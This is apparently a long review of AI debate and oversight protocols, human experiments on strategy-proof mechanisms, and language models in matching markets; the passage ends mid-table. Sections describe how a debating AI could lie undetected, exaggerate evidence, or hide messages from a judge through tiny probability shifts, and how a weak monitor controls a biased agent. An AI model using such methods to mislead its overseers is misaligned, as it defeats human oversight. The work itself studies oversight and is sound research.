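In the general proof, Bob improves his estimates by simulating Alice until she can't distinguish them from the truth. This takes more computing power than Alice uses, and the bound on the extra computation includes a factor of q·2^(2q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about 10 million for ten sub-claims and impossibly large for 99, so the theorem is useful only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

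If Alice is honest, however, Bob can undermine her correct argument by slightly lowering every probability. If ten sub-claims must all be right, lowering each from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion to about 90%. The theorem therefore assumes that honest arguments are stable. If the probability of every sub-claim changes by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ρε, where ρ is 1/2 in the main theorem. For example, an argument can be stable if it has three independent pieces of evidence and any two are enough. Lowering each from 100% to 90% then lowers the conclusion only to about 97%.

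Only completeness depends on stability. If a true claim has no stable argument, Alice may be unable to win with it, but Bob can still defeat her when she lies. However, one way to make an argument stable is to collect many independent pieces of evidence, and the protocol does not check that they are independent. Five studies based on the same flawed dataset could pass as five separate pieces of evidence, so this method creates a safety risk.

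In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on a forum for alignment researchers, where Barnes replied that it did not solve the 2020 examples. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs in which every step must be right. Barnes thought the difficulty had always been recognising good arguments, since a judge can achieve soundness by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. Irving told another reader that the estimator also needs the prover's knowledge. If the prover is a much stronger or very different model, it may find arguments that the estimator can't answer.

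The guarantee is weaker than the 2023 one in two other ways. First, soundness holds only on average over a given range of questions. At equilibrium, Alice is right with probability above 1 − 4ε, so with ε = 0.01 she could be wrong on almost 4% of questions, possibly including the most important ones. Second, the equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to her strategy first, because the proof builds Bob's strategy from hers.

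### A protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy

In October 2026, Li and colleagues removed both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In their example, the AI research agent, Alice, relies on a statistical assumption in her social-science paper. The debaters and the judge agree to accept the assumption if most published papers in the area are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 are correct and support the assumption.

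If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 that Alice named do not. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of finding a false claim. In fractions, Alice asserts that 2/3 of the sub-claims are true when at most 1/2 are, so she lies about at least 1/6 of all the sub-claims, which is at least 1/4 of those she asserts.

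If Alice had named only 50 papers, a single false one would overturn the majority, and Bob might have a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses immediately.

| Papers Alice names, out of 99 | Fewest false claims if she is wrong | Chance that one random check finds a false claim | Sensitivity ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
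| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column shows the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues use to extend the idea beyond majority votes. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. The weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and Bob makes the total as small as he can:

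ρ = min Σ tᵢ, such that the sum of tᵢ over each sensitive block is at least 1.

With 66 papers named, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each paper is enough. This gives ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ.

To prove this, suppose Alice's conclusion is false but follows from her answers. Correcting all her false answers would reverse the conclusion, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

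A full debate repeats this at several levels. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and answers each of them. She loses if her answers do not support her conclusion, or if the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit ρ. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim, and Alice splits that one. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim Bob picked, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her. If her original answer was false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses.

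With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in each run. His chance of missing it in all N runs is at most (63/64)ᴺ, which first falls below 5% at N = 191. Each run needs at most one human judgment, so 191 judgments are enough for a 95% chance of detection. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments.

The saving disappears if the argument is too deep or too sensitive. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, 95% detection takes about 3 million runs. If a conclusion requires all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99, and even three levels take about 2.9 million runs. That is three times as many judgments as checking everything. The 2023 protocol could settle a dispute over the same tree with one human judgment, but the debaters would first have to work through the whole tree. In the new protocol, Alice answers 297 sub-claims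 per run.

An honest Alice with a suitable argument for a true answer wins every run, so no other strategy can do better. Bob's sampling rule is only approximately dominant, because he may still miss a false answer 5% of the time after 191 runs. He could do better if he knew where the lie was. This guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike the 2025 guarantee.

The theorem requires that Alice can find an argument whose sensitivity stays within the limit at every level and answer every sub-claim in it. Without such an argument, honesty may no longer be her best strategy. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. Alice's conclusion is true, but she loses immediately if she reports the evidence honestly. If she says that 66 papers support it, she might not be caught. A limit on sensitivity can therefore reward exaggeration when the evidence is close to evenly balanced.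 Barnes's objection to the 2025 protocol also applies here, because the new protocol covers the same class of problems.

### The lower bound and the perfect judge

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better on the same argument. They consider a checker who can see the whole tree of sub-claims, gets help from an honest Bob, and may ask for m human judgments. Every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ.

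The checker cannot examine every claim, so there is always a set of bottom-level claims that it rarely examines and that would reverse the conclusion if they were reversed. Reversing them changes the checker's behavior with probability at most m/ρᵈ, where m is the number of judgments it makes and d is the number of levels. To be right 95% of the time both before and after the reversal, the checker needs at least 0.9ρᵈ judgments. For ρ = 4 and three levels, the minimum is 58 judgments, and the protocol uses 191, a little over three times as many. The ratio stays about the same for deeper arguments.

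A much better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgments. The most direct way would be to read human judgment like computer code. Li and colleagues consider this implausible, but they leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way could help.

The theorem also assumes that the black box is always right, which matters more when runs are repeated. Suppose judges wrongly reject a true claim 1% of the time and their errors are independent. An honest Alice then survives all 191 runs with probability 0.99¹⁹¹, or about 15%. The designer could allow her a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only about 1.5 percentage points more often than an honest one. Telling them apart would take more runs and a good estimate of the judges' error rate. If the judges share a bias, more runs may only repeat the same mistake. In 2023, Brown-Cohen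 and colleagues listed judges who answer some questions wrongly as an open problem.

### Reading less of the debate, and using one AI

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the work oversight requires by the number of bits the judge must read, rather than the number of human judgments. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, which take three more. For a circuit with about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

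They prove that for any problem debate can solve efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. But the debaters in this model again have unlimited computing power, so the result does not help with obfuscated arguments. The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort, because reading a bit that means "this study is sound" takes a moment, while checking it could take a week.

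Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use one AI instead of two. They question the assumptions that two debaters have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. A single AI cannot prove every kind of claim to a checker who relies on a black box for judgments, because the answer may depend on all of a huge number of judgments. But it can prove the result of a computation that is robust, meaning that the output stays the same when a small fraction ε of those judgments change. The version that needs the fewest judgments uses a number proportional to 1/ε, but it protects only against a cheating AI with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for black boxes with a particular algebraic structure, which could represent a database.

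Their robustness condition resembles low sensitivity, and Li and colleagues show that for a single step it is a special case of low sensitivity. Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar conclusion from their experiments. If no one can write out the whole argument, a designer who wants a weak judge to check it with little effort should first ask whether a few errors could overturn it.

### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

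Even when the verdict is correct, a debater may still have some freedom to influence what else the judge believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose it is, and many true facts would show this. If Alice, who is arguing that the bridge is unsafe, also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, she can choose facts that suggest it. She wins honestly, but the judge also forms a belief about the cause, which was never debated.

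Holland and colleagues analyse this using the 2023 protocol in which Alice states a probability for each step. Both debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so an honest Bob must tolerate small differences. Alice can use this tolerance to send a hidden message, by raising every probability slightly to signal one thing or lowering them all slightly to signal another.

If she shifts each probability by less than 1/(16d), where d is 150K, her chance of winning hardly changes. With K = 1, that limit is about 0.04 percentage points. The information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the message is clear. At 0.04 points per step, making the message clear could take millions of steps, so this is mainly a concern for very long debates. The bridge example doesn't require a long debate, because choosing among true facts can affect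 the judge much more than tiny changes in probability.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average while a constant shift remains, so the protocol can catch shifts of about 1/(d√W). With W = 1,024, that is half the largest shift Alice could previously make safely. The judge must check more, and the guarantee covers only this kind of constant shift. A developer who wants to control what people learn from a debate would therefore need to examine the transcripts as well as the verdicts.

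### A weak monitor that sets the rewards

The debate theorems assume that AIs want to win. Bergemann and colleagues (September 2026) instead ask whether a weaker AI could control a strong agent by choosing its rewards when the designer doesn't know the agent's preferences.

In their model, the best action for people is a number θ, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The strong agent sees θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The weak monitor cannot see θ but knows b, perhaps from reading the agent's reasoning. The monitor has its own bias, w, and prefers θ + w. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action it prefers.

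The designer can give the monitor different amounts of power. It might only approve the agent or impose a default action of 1/2, it might limit the agent to certain actions, or it might set a reward for every action. If w = 0.1, the formulas in the paper give these average losses for people:

| Agent's bias | Approve or reject | Limit the actions | Set the rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
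| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

A monitor with full control over rewards cancels the agent's bias but introduces its own. This helps if the agent has a large bias and harms if it has none.

Bergemann and colleagues then design a restricted menu of rewards that also removes the effect of the monitor's bias. The monitor reports the agent's bias as b̂, and the agent receives −2b̂a for choosing an action a between 0 and 1. If the report is true, this reward exactly cancels the agent's bias. The menu also offers rewards for two extreme actions outside that range, set so that a false report sometimes leads the agent to take one of them.

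Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3, the monitor's is 0.1, and the upper extreme is 1.8. The monitor has an incentive to report 0.2, which would leave the agent with a bias of 0.1, the same as its own. But the agent would then choose 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9, and the monitor's average loss would be 0.056, compared with 0.010 under truthful reporting. The monitor therefore does better to report the true bias of 0.3, and the agent then chooses θ. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

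The theorem assumes that the monitor may be biased but does not make mistakes. If an honest monitor reads a bias of 0.3 as 0.25, the agent takes the extreme action in 5% of cases. The designer therefore needs an extreme action that the monitor wants to avoid but that would not be disastrous if the agent took it. Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately stylized, and the model does not include collusion between the monitor and the agent.

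They also show that a designer can bring two biased agents' actions as close to θ as desired by making their rewards depend on the gap between the actions. But the designer must know exactly how one agent's bias relates to the other's, and Wilson thought a mechanism should not depend on private details of that sort.

### What each scheme assumes

None of these theorems proves that ordinary training will lead an AI to its best strategy. The schemes that consult people also treat human judgment as correct, or use the average opinion of raters as the standard. The table lists their other main assumptions.

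| Scheme | What the theorem establishes | What the AIs must be like | What else must hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original debate, by Irving and colleagues | Optimal play gives correct answers to PSPACE problems | Both have unlimited computing power | The judge is an algorithm that never errs |
| Doubly-efficient debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues | The honest side is favoured even against an opponent with unlimited computing power | They predict human judgments accurately and can write out the full argument | A person could check the full argument; small errors have limited effects if judges vary |
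| Prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Answers are mostly correct on average, at a Stackelberg equilibrium | They have similar knowledge, and Alice can answer her own sub-claims | True claims have stable arguments with few sub-claims per step |
| Low-sensitivity debate, by Li and colleagues | Honesty is a dominant strategy on each question, approximately so for Bob | Alice can find a suitable argument and answer its sub-claims | Sensitivity stays within the limit, and the argument is not too deep |
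| Debate with few bits read, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues | The judge reads a number of bits that grows with log n | Both have unlimited computing power | Everyone knows the exact computation in dispute |
| Proof by a single AI, by Chen and colleagues | The checker rejects false claims with high probability | One AI can carry out the computation; some versions also limit a cheating AI's computing power | The computation is robust, or the black box has a suitable algebraic structure |
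| Weak monitor with a reward menu, by Bergemann and colleagues | The strong agent takes the action that people prefer | The monitor knows the agent's bias exactly, and both have the preferences in the model | The designer knows a limit on the monitor's bias and can offer extreme actions |

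## How people behave when honesty is provably their best strategy

A proof that honesty is a dominant strategy does not show that participants will find it. Honesty is hard to check in a real market, because nobody else knows what an item is worth to a bidder or how a medical student really ranks hospitals. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the values. They tell a participant that a prize is worth $70 to her, pay her $70 minus the price if she wins, and see how far her bid is from $70.

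### Sealed bids and rising prices

In a 1987 experiment that Li recounts, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin had some participants bid in second-price sealed-bid auctions and others in ascending auctions. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival quit. The two formats are equivalent in theory, because each bidder in effect chooses a price at which to quit and the winner pays the second-highest of these prices. Quitting at one's true value is a dominant strategy in both, so the price should always equal the second-highest value.

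Prices were at or near the prediction 76% of the time in the ascending auctions, but at most 20% of the time in the sealed-bid auctions, where they were still far from it after 30 rounds. Overbidding is a tempting mistake in a sealed-bid auction because it increases the chance of winning and often costs nothing.

### When the best strategy is obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explained the difference by looking at the comparisons a bidder has to make. The inequality for an ordinary dominant strategy, u(s*, r) ≥ u(s, r), has the same r on both sides, so a bidder has to check it case by case for the rivals' possible bids. An obviously dominant strategy meets a stricter test. At the first point where s* and an alternative s call for different choices,

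min u(s*, r) ≥ max u(s, r),

where the minimum and the maximum each cover everything the others might do, given that play has reached that point. In other words, the worst outcome of s* is at least as good as the best outcome of the alternative. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if honesty passes this test for every participant.

Suppose a bidder values the item at 100 and the price in an ascending auction has reached 60. Quitting now earns zero, and staying until 100 earns zero at worst, so she should stay. Once the price passes 100, staying can never earn her more than zero, so she should quit. She doesn't need to think about her rivals at either point.

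In a second-price sealed-bid auction, a bidder who values the item at 100 may wonder whether to bid 120 instead. An honest bid could lose and earn zero, while a bid of 120 could win at a price of 10 and earn 90. The honest bid would also have won at that price, but she can see this only by comparing the two bids against the same rival bid. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person could recognise it as dominant without making any such comparison.

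The stricter property, obvious strategy-proofness, also helps with two problems with sealed bids. Members of a group can't all gain by deviating together unless they pay each other on the side. Participants also need less trust in whoever runs the mechanism. If the seller in an ascending auction uses a fake bidder to push up the price, a real bidder still does best to stay in until the price reaches her value.

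To test the idea, Li put 144 students in groups of four. Eighteen groups played ten rounds of the ascending auction and eighteen played the sealed-bid auction. Kagel and colleagues had compared only two groups of each kind. Each of Li's groups then played an unfamiliar variant of its auction, in which the price included a hidden surcharge of up to $3.

In the last game, which had no bidding, four people each received one prize in a random order of priority, and everyone could see what all the prizes were worth. In one version, they ranked the prizes in advance, and a computer gave each person in turn their highest-ranked prize that was still available. In the other, they picked a prize when their turn came. Honesty is a dominant strategy in both versions but obviously dominant only in the second.

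| Game | Measure | Strategy-proof only | Obviously strategy-proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auction, rounds 1–5 | Average price error | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction, rounds 6–10 | Average price error | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge, rounds 1–5 | Average price error | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with surcharge, rounds 6–10 | Average price error | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Choosing prizes, ten rounds | Games with the wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |
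| Choosing prizes, one round, higher stakes | Games with the wrong outcome | 40% | 8% |

The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. The sealed-bid errors are large compared with the winner's expected profit under honest bidding, which was only about $4. The surcharge results suggest that familiarity alone does not explain why people did better in ascending auctions.

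In the prize game, participants only had to list sums of money from largest to smallest, yet 29% of their lists were wrong. The most common mistake was to swap the top two prizes. When 404 new participants played a single round for prizes twelve times as large, 33% of lists were wrong.

Obviousness may not be the only cause of these differences. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) repeated the auction experiment in *Obviousness around the clock*. Li reports that they found people bid truthfully more often in a second-price auction when its presentation makes the link to an ascending auction clear. Better presentation can therefore achieve some of the improvement without changing the rules.

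A mechanism can fail to produce its intended outcome even when honesty is provably each person's best strategy. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) reports an experiment in which pairs of people divided 20 units of a good. Each person had an ideal amount and earned less the further they ended up from it. The intended division gave each person 10 if both ideals were above 10 or both were below. Otherwise, the person whose ideal was closer to 10 got that amount, and the other got the rest. When participants were simply asked to report their ideals, honesty was a dominant strategy, but pairs reached the intended division about half the time.

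An obviously strategy-proof version did no better. It started both people at 10 and moved one unit at a time until somebody stopped. Participants chose correctly more often at each step, but they had more chances to go wrong. Somebody who is right 95% of the time at each step gets through seven steps without an error only about 70% of the time. The most helpful version used the simple report but showed both people's tentative answers, and the resulting division, before the answers became final.

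Chess players show an extreme case of the same limit when they miss forced wins. Playing a forced win is even obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is a win, but finding it requires planning many moves ahead. By contrast, an ascending auction is easy partly because a bidder can play perfectly by deciding, at each price, whether to stay for one more step.

### Medical students and the residency match

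The National Resident Matching Program now uses a version of deferred acceptance in which applicants propose, adjusted for couples. According to Li, simulations suggest that an applicant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false ranking. The program prominently advises applicants to rank honestly, but 17% of those who answered a survey said they had not.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, tested 1,714 medical students from 25 American schools. The students had just submitted their real residency rankings and did not yet know the results. They ranked five hypothetical hospital programs that would pay them $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50 in gift cards. A computer then ran the match with simulated competitors, using the same algorithm as the real one.

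The students' best strategy was simply to rank the programs by how much money each paid, but 23.3% did not. About two-thirds of these students listed all five programs but in the wrong order, and the rest left out at least one. They earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for those who ranked honestly. Misreporting doesn't account for all of this gap, because students whom the experimenters had given low test scores were more likely to misreport and would have earned less anyway.

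Students' behavior in the experiment seems related to their behavior in the real match. Among students who admitted misreporting their preferences in the real match, 33.0% also did so in the experiment, compared with 22.6% of the others. Students who had received advice from the matching program's website were about 10 percentage points more likely to rank honestly, after the researchers controlled for other factors. Advice from fellow students made no clear difference. The researchers did not assign the advice, so careful students may have been more likely to look for it.

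A designer can't easily solve this by making deferred acceptance obviously strategy-proof. Rees-Jones and Skowronek cite a proof that no mechanism that always produces stable matchings has that property. If stability matters, participants have to understand why honesty is their best strategy or trust someone who tells them it is.

Researchers have also found errors in real applications by looking for rankings that almost no plausible preference could explain. Li describes studies of applicants to graduate psychology degrees in Israel and undergraduate degrees in Hungary. Some applicants ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. The Israeli organisers had shown applicants in a lecture that honesty was the best strategy.

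Most of these errors did not hurt the applicant. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (Meisner and von Wangenheim, 2022) collects estimates that 2% to 8% of the obvious errors in Israel left the applicant worse off, as did 12% to 19% in Hungary and 1% to 20% in a similar Australian study. But the harmful errors in Hungary cost applicants about $3,000 to $3,500 each. Counting obvious errors also can't show how many applicants misreported in less obvious ways.

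### Boston's case for strategy-proofness

Until 2005, Boston assigned school places by a rule that filled as many first choices as possible before looking at second choices. Suppose a family's true first choice is school A, where it has little chance, and its second is school B, where it has good priority. If the family ranks honestly and misses A, B may already be full of students who ranked it first. Ranking B first is safer, but the family has to know this. Deferred acceptance removes the problem, because B's places remain provisional and the family can still claim one after A rejects it.

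A central reason for Boston's switch to deferred acceptance in 2005 was fairness to families who did not know how to play the old system. Rees-Jones and Skowronek describe the general argument that when a rule rewards strategy, the families who understand it, who are disproportionately affluent, gain at the expense of those who rank schools honestly. A strategy-proof rule was supposed to "level the playing field".

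Laboratory evidence also influenced the decision. School choice experiments consistently found that people misreport less under deferred acceptance than under Boston's old rule, though some still misreport. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) lists results for deferred acceptance in which between 16% and more than 90% of participants reported truthfully, depending on the design.

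A strategy-proof rule doesn't reward clever strategies, but it may still be unfair because it penalises people who wrongly think they need one. In the residency experiment, women were 8 percentage points more likely than men to misreport, and students who did worse on a reasoning test were also more likely to misreport.

### Misreports that change nothing

Nearly all earlier school-choice experiments used students, although parents usually choose schools. Freer and colleagues recruited 324 parents in and around Colchester, England, and assigned each a set of preferences over seven schools, with payments ranging from £55 for a place at the first choice to £2 for a place at the last. Parents competed in groups of eighteen for eighteen places. Each parent could see their priority at every school and how many others would earn the most there.

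The researchers compared deferred acceptance with two rules that are not strategy-proof. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance overrides some priorities to give students places they prefer. The rank-minimizing rule ignores priorities and assigns students to schools they rank as highly as possible on average.

| | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimizing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
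| Parents who reported truthfully | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Parents whose misreport changed their own result | 13% | 27% | 47% |
| Parents who gained from misreporting | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Parents who lost from misreporting | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Average rank of assigned school (1 is best) | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |

Parents were no more honest under deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof, than under the rank-minimizing rule. However, only about 18% of misreports under deferred acceptance changed the parent's own result, compared with about 61% under the rank-minimizing rule. A parent who moves an unattainable school down her list under deferred acceptance usually ends up with the same place. She can lose a good place by doing the same under the rank-minimizing rule, because it uses the whole ranking to decide which parents give up places to others.

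The 26% figure partly reflects a strict measure that counted parents as truthful only if they put all seven schools in exactly the right order. Showing parents how popular each school was may also have encouraged them to strategise. Among parents guaranteed a place at their favourite school, only 4% failed to rank it first under deferred acceptance, compared with 33% of students.

This is a good result for deferred acceptance if the aim is to protect participants from their own mistakes, but some other guarantees held less well. If everyone ranked schools honestly, nobody under deferred acceptance would miss out on a school they preferred to their own while someone with lower priority got in. With the rankings parents actually submitted, this happened to about 14% of participants, compared with 51% under the rank-minimizing rule.

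Misreports also do damage when someone uses the rankings to learn what people want. A city that counts first choices to decide which school to expand will underestimate demand for a school that many families think they can't get into. Meisner and von Wangenheim raise a similar concern about affirmative action, since officials may conclude that some students don't want a place at a school when they have only given up hope of getting one. An AI supervisor often relies on reports for information too. If it asks a system whether the system's work contains an error, a false answer is a failure even when it doesn't change the system's reward.

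### When explaining the incentives backfires

Several debate protocols ask participants to state probabilities, and economists have long used payment rules that make it optimal to report probabilities honestly. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a leading one, the binarized scoring rule. A computer picks a red or a blue urn, and participants learn the true probability p that it picked red. They then report a probability q. Their chance of winning $8 is 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue.

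Weighting the two cases by p and 1 − p gives an overall chance of winning of

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and reporting q = p makes it zero. This gives participants the best chance of the prize, whatever their attitude to risk. They didn't have to work out p, because the experimenters had just told them its value.

All participants also learned that an accurate report would maximize their chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payments:

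| Information about payments | False reports, all cases | False reports when p was not 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full numbers for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full numbers and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives for honesty made them less honest. A fourth group started without information about its chances of winning, but after each round it saw the chances its own reports had given it. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

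The false reports in the group with full numbers tended toward 50%, and the payment rule may explain why. When p is 80%, changing a report from 80% to 70% lowers the chance of winning on red from 96% to 91%, but raises it on blue from 36% to 51%. This can appeal to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue, or who wants some protection if blue comes up. Some participants wrote that they stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning either way.

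The errors also changed a scientific conclusion. An earlier study had found that men were more confident than women about their performance, and that this helped explain why more men chose to compete in a tournament. Danz and colleagues repeated the study with the scoring rule and found the confidence gap only when participants did not see the payment numbers.

The problem extends beyond one payment rule. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) also found more false reports when participants learned the details of a different rule that makes honesty the best strategy. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

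### Why people misreport

Distrust of the organisers explains little of the misreporting in the residency match. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that 97.3% of the students trusted the program to run the algorithm honestly. The remaining students were too few for the study to measure the effect of doubt precisely, and too few to account for the 23% of students who misreported. Many students distrusted the hospitals, but they were slightly more likely to rank honestly. Distrust could matter more where a designer has a worse reputation or has made false claims before.

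More evidence supports confusion as an explanation. People make fewer mistakes in ascending auctions, where they have less to work out, and the calculator reduced false reports about the urns. Danz and colleagues estimate that, when p was not 50%, about 38% of false reports came from the task itself, 25% from failing to combine the two chances of winning, and 37% from something else about the incentives.

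But some people who misreport do understand the basic rules. In the experiment with parents, 88% passed a quiz on the mechanism within the time limit. Parents who scored higher on a reasoning test tended to report less truthfully, although the medical students had shown the opposite pattern. Able people may be more likely to look for a clever strategy, and also more likely to realise that there isn't one, so the overall effect could go either way.

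Mistakes also often lose participants little money. Under the scoring rule, an error of 10 percentage points lowers the chance of winning $8 by only 1 percentage point, or 8 cents on average. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, a participant who is nearly right gets almost no signal, as would an AI trained on such a reward. Small losses can explain why people fail to learn, but not why they depart from honesty in the first place. Raising the stakes has not helped much. Errors were about as common in Li's prize game with the larger prizes, and doubling the payments to students in the school experiment had no statistically significant effect.

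The remaining explanation is that some of these people are not making a mistake. Meisner and von Wangenheim suppose that applicants compare the result with what they had expected, and that a disappointment hurts more than an equally large pleasant surprise pleases. Let Λ be the difference in weight between the two. Suppose a student is sure of a place at a local school and has a probability p of getting into an elite school that is worth D more to her. Applying to the elite school changes her expected satisfaction by

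pD − Λp(1 − p)D.

With p = 10%, D = 100 and Λ = 2, she expects to gain 10 from the better place but lose 18 through disappointment, so she is better off not applying. In general, she should leave the school off her list when Λ(1 − p) is greater than 1. Honest ranking is not a dominant strategy for such a student, because the theorem assumes she cares only about where she ends up. She also cares about disappointment, so a better explanation of the algorithm would not change her mind.

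This theory fits the finding that applicants with poor prospects misreport more often. In the residency experiment, the rate was 28.6% in the second-lowest tenth of assigned test scores and 14.0% in the second-highest. But these applicants also lose less by misreporting, which could explain the pattern too. Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked half the students to state where they expected to match before ranking the programs. This made no difference, which is weak evidence against the theory.

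In *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, Kloosterman and Troyan (2024) looked for a related effect with real goods, including a backpack, a water bottle and a mug. They measured how much people valued each item before and after a matching mechanism assigned them one. Under the strategy-proof mechanism, people who received their top-ranked item valued it at $2.87 more than before, while those who received their last-ranked one valued it at $0.69 less. Under Boston's old rule, the average values showed no clear pattern. Officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told the researchers that they prefer a Boston-type rule partly because parents dislike getting a school they ranked low.

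In Li's prize game, it is hard to tell whether people misreport their preferences out of confusion or to avoid disappointment, because letting them pick in turn removes both causes. Someone who can see which prizes are left doesn't have to compare hypothetical cases or risk hoping for a prize they won't get. A designer who can use this format may therefore not need to know which explanation is right, as long as the format doesn't require a long series of correct choices.

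## How language models behave in mechanisms with truthfulness proofs

A language model told to maximize its payoff might behave more like the participant the proofs assume than people do, especially since its training data probably include textbook accounts of the same mechanisms. In experiments, models have often been more truthful than people, but a proof of strategy-proofness has not reliably predicted in which mechanisms this happens.

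### Matching markets

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reports on matching markets in which every participant was a language model, either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents applied for five places, and each could see everyone's preferences and priorities, which makes it easier to look for a lie that would get it a better place. The researchers described the market as hiring, high-school admissions or nursery allocation, used five sets of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times.

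They compared five rules, including deferred acceptance and Boston's old rule. Random serial dictatorship puts the students in a random order and gives each in turn their highest-ranked remaining place, much like Li's prize game. The other two rules, top trading cycles and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, address a weakness of deferred acceptance, which can leave two students each wanting the other's place.

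Suppose three schools, X, Y and Z, have one place each. Ann wants X, then Z. Ben wants X, then Y. Cara wants Y, then X. School X ranks Cara first, then Ann, then Ben, and school Y ranks Ben above Cara. Under deferred acceptance, Ann and Ben first apply to X, and Cara applies to Y. X tentatively accepts Ann and rejects Ben. Ben then applies to Y, which rejects Cara to take him, and Cara applies to X, which rejects Ann to take her. Ann ends up at Z, Ben at Y and Cara at X, although Ben and Cara would both prefer to swap places.

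Top trading cycles lets Ben and Cara swap. Every student points at their favourite school, and every school points at the student with the highest priority there. Ben points at X, X at Cara, Cara at Y, and Y at Ben, completing a cycle. Students in a cycle get the schools they point at, and the remaining students repeat the process with the remaining schools, so Ann gets Z. The rule is strategy-proof because a student cannot break up a cycle that doesn't include her, so she could not have obtained the schools assigned in earlier cycles. When she joins a cycle, she gets her favourite of the schools that remain.

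Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance produces the same result in a different way. It first runs deferred acceptance and identifies applicants like Ann, whom X tentatively accepted, rejecting Ben as a result, but later rejected too. Her application kept Ben out of X without benefiting her, so the rule removes X from her list and runs again. Ben now gets X and Cara gets Y. In some markets, however, a student can gain by misreporting their preferences.

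The table shows how often participants reported their true ranking.

| Rule | Strategy-proof? | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |

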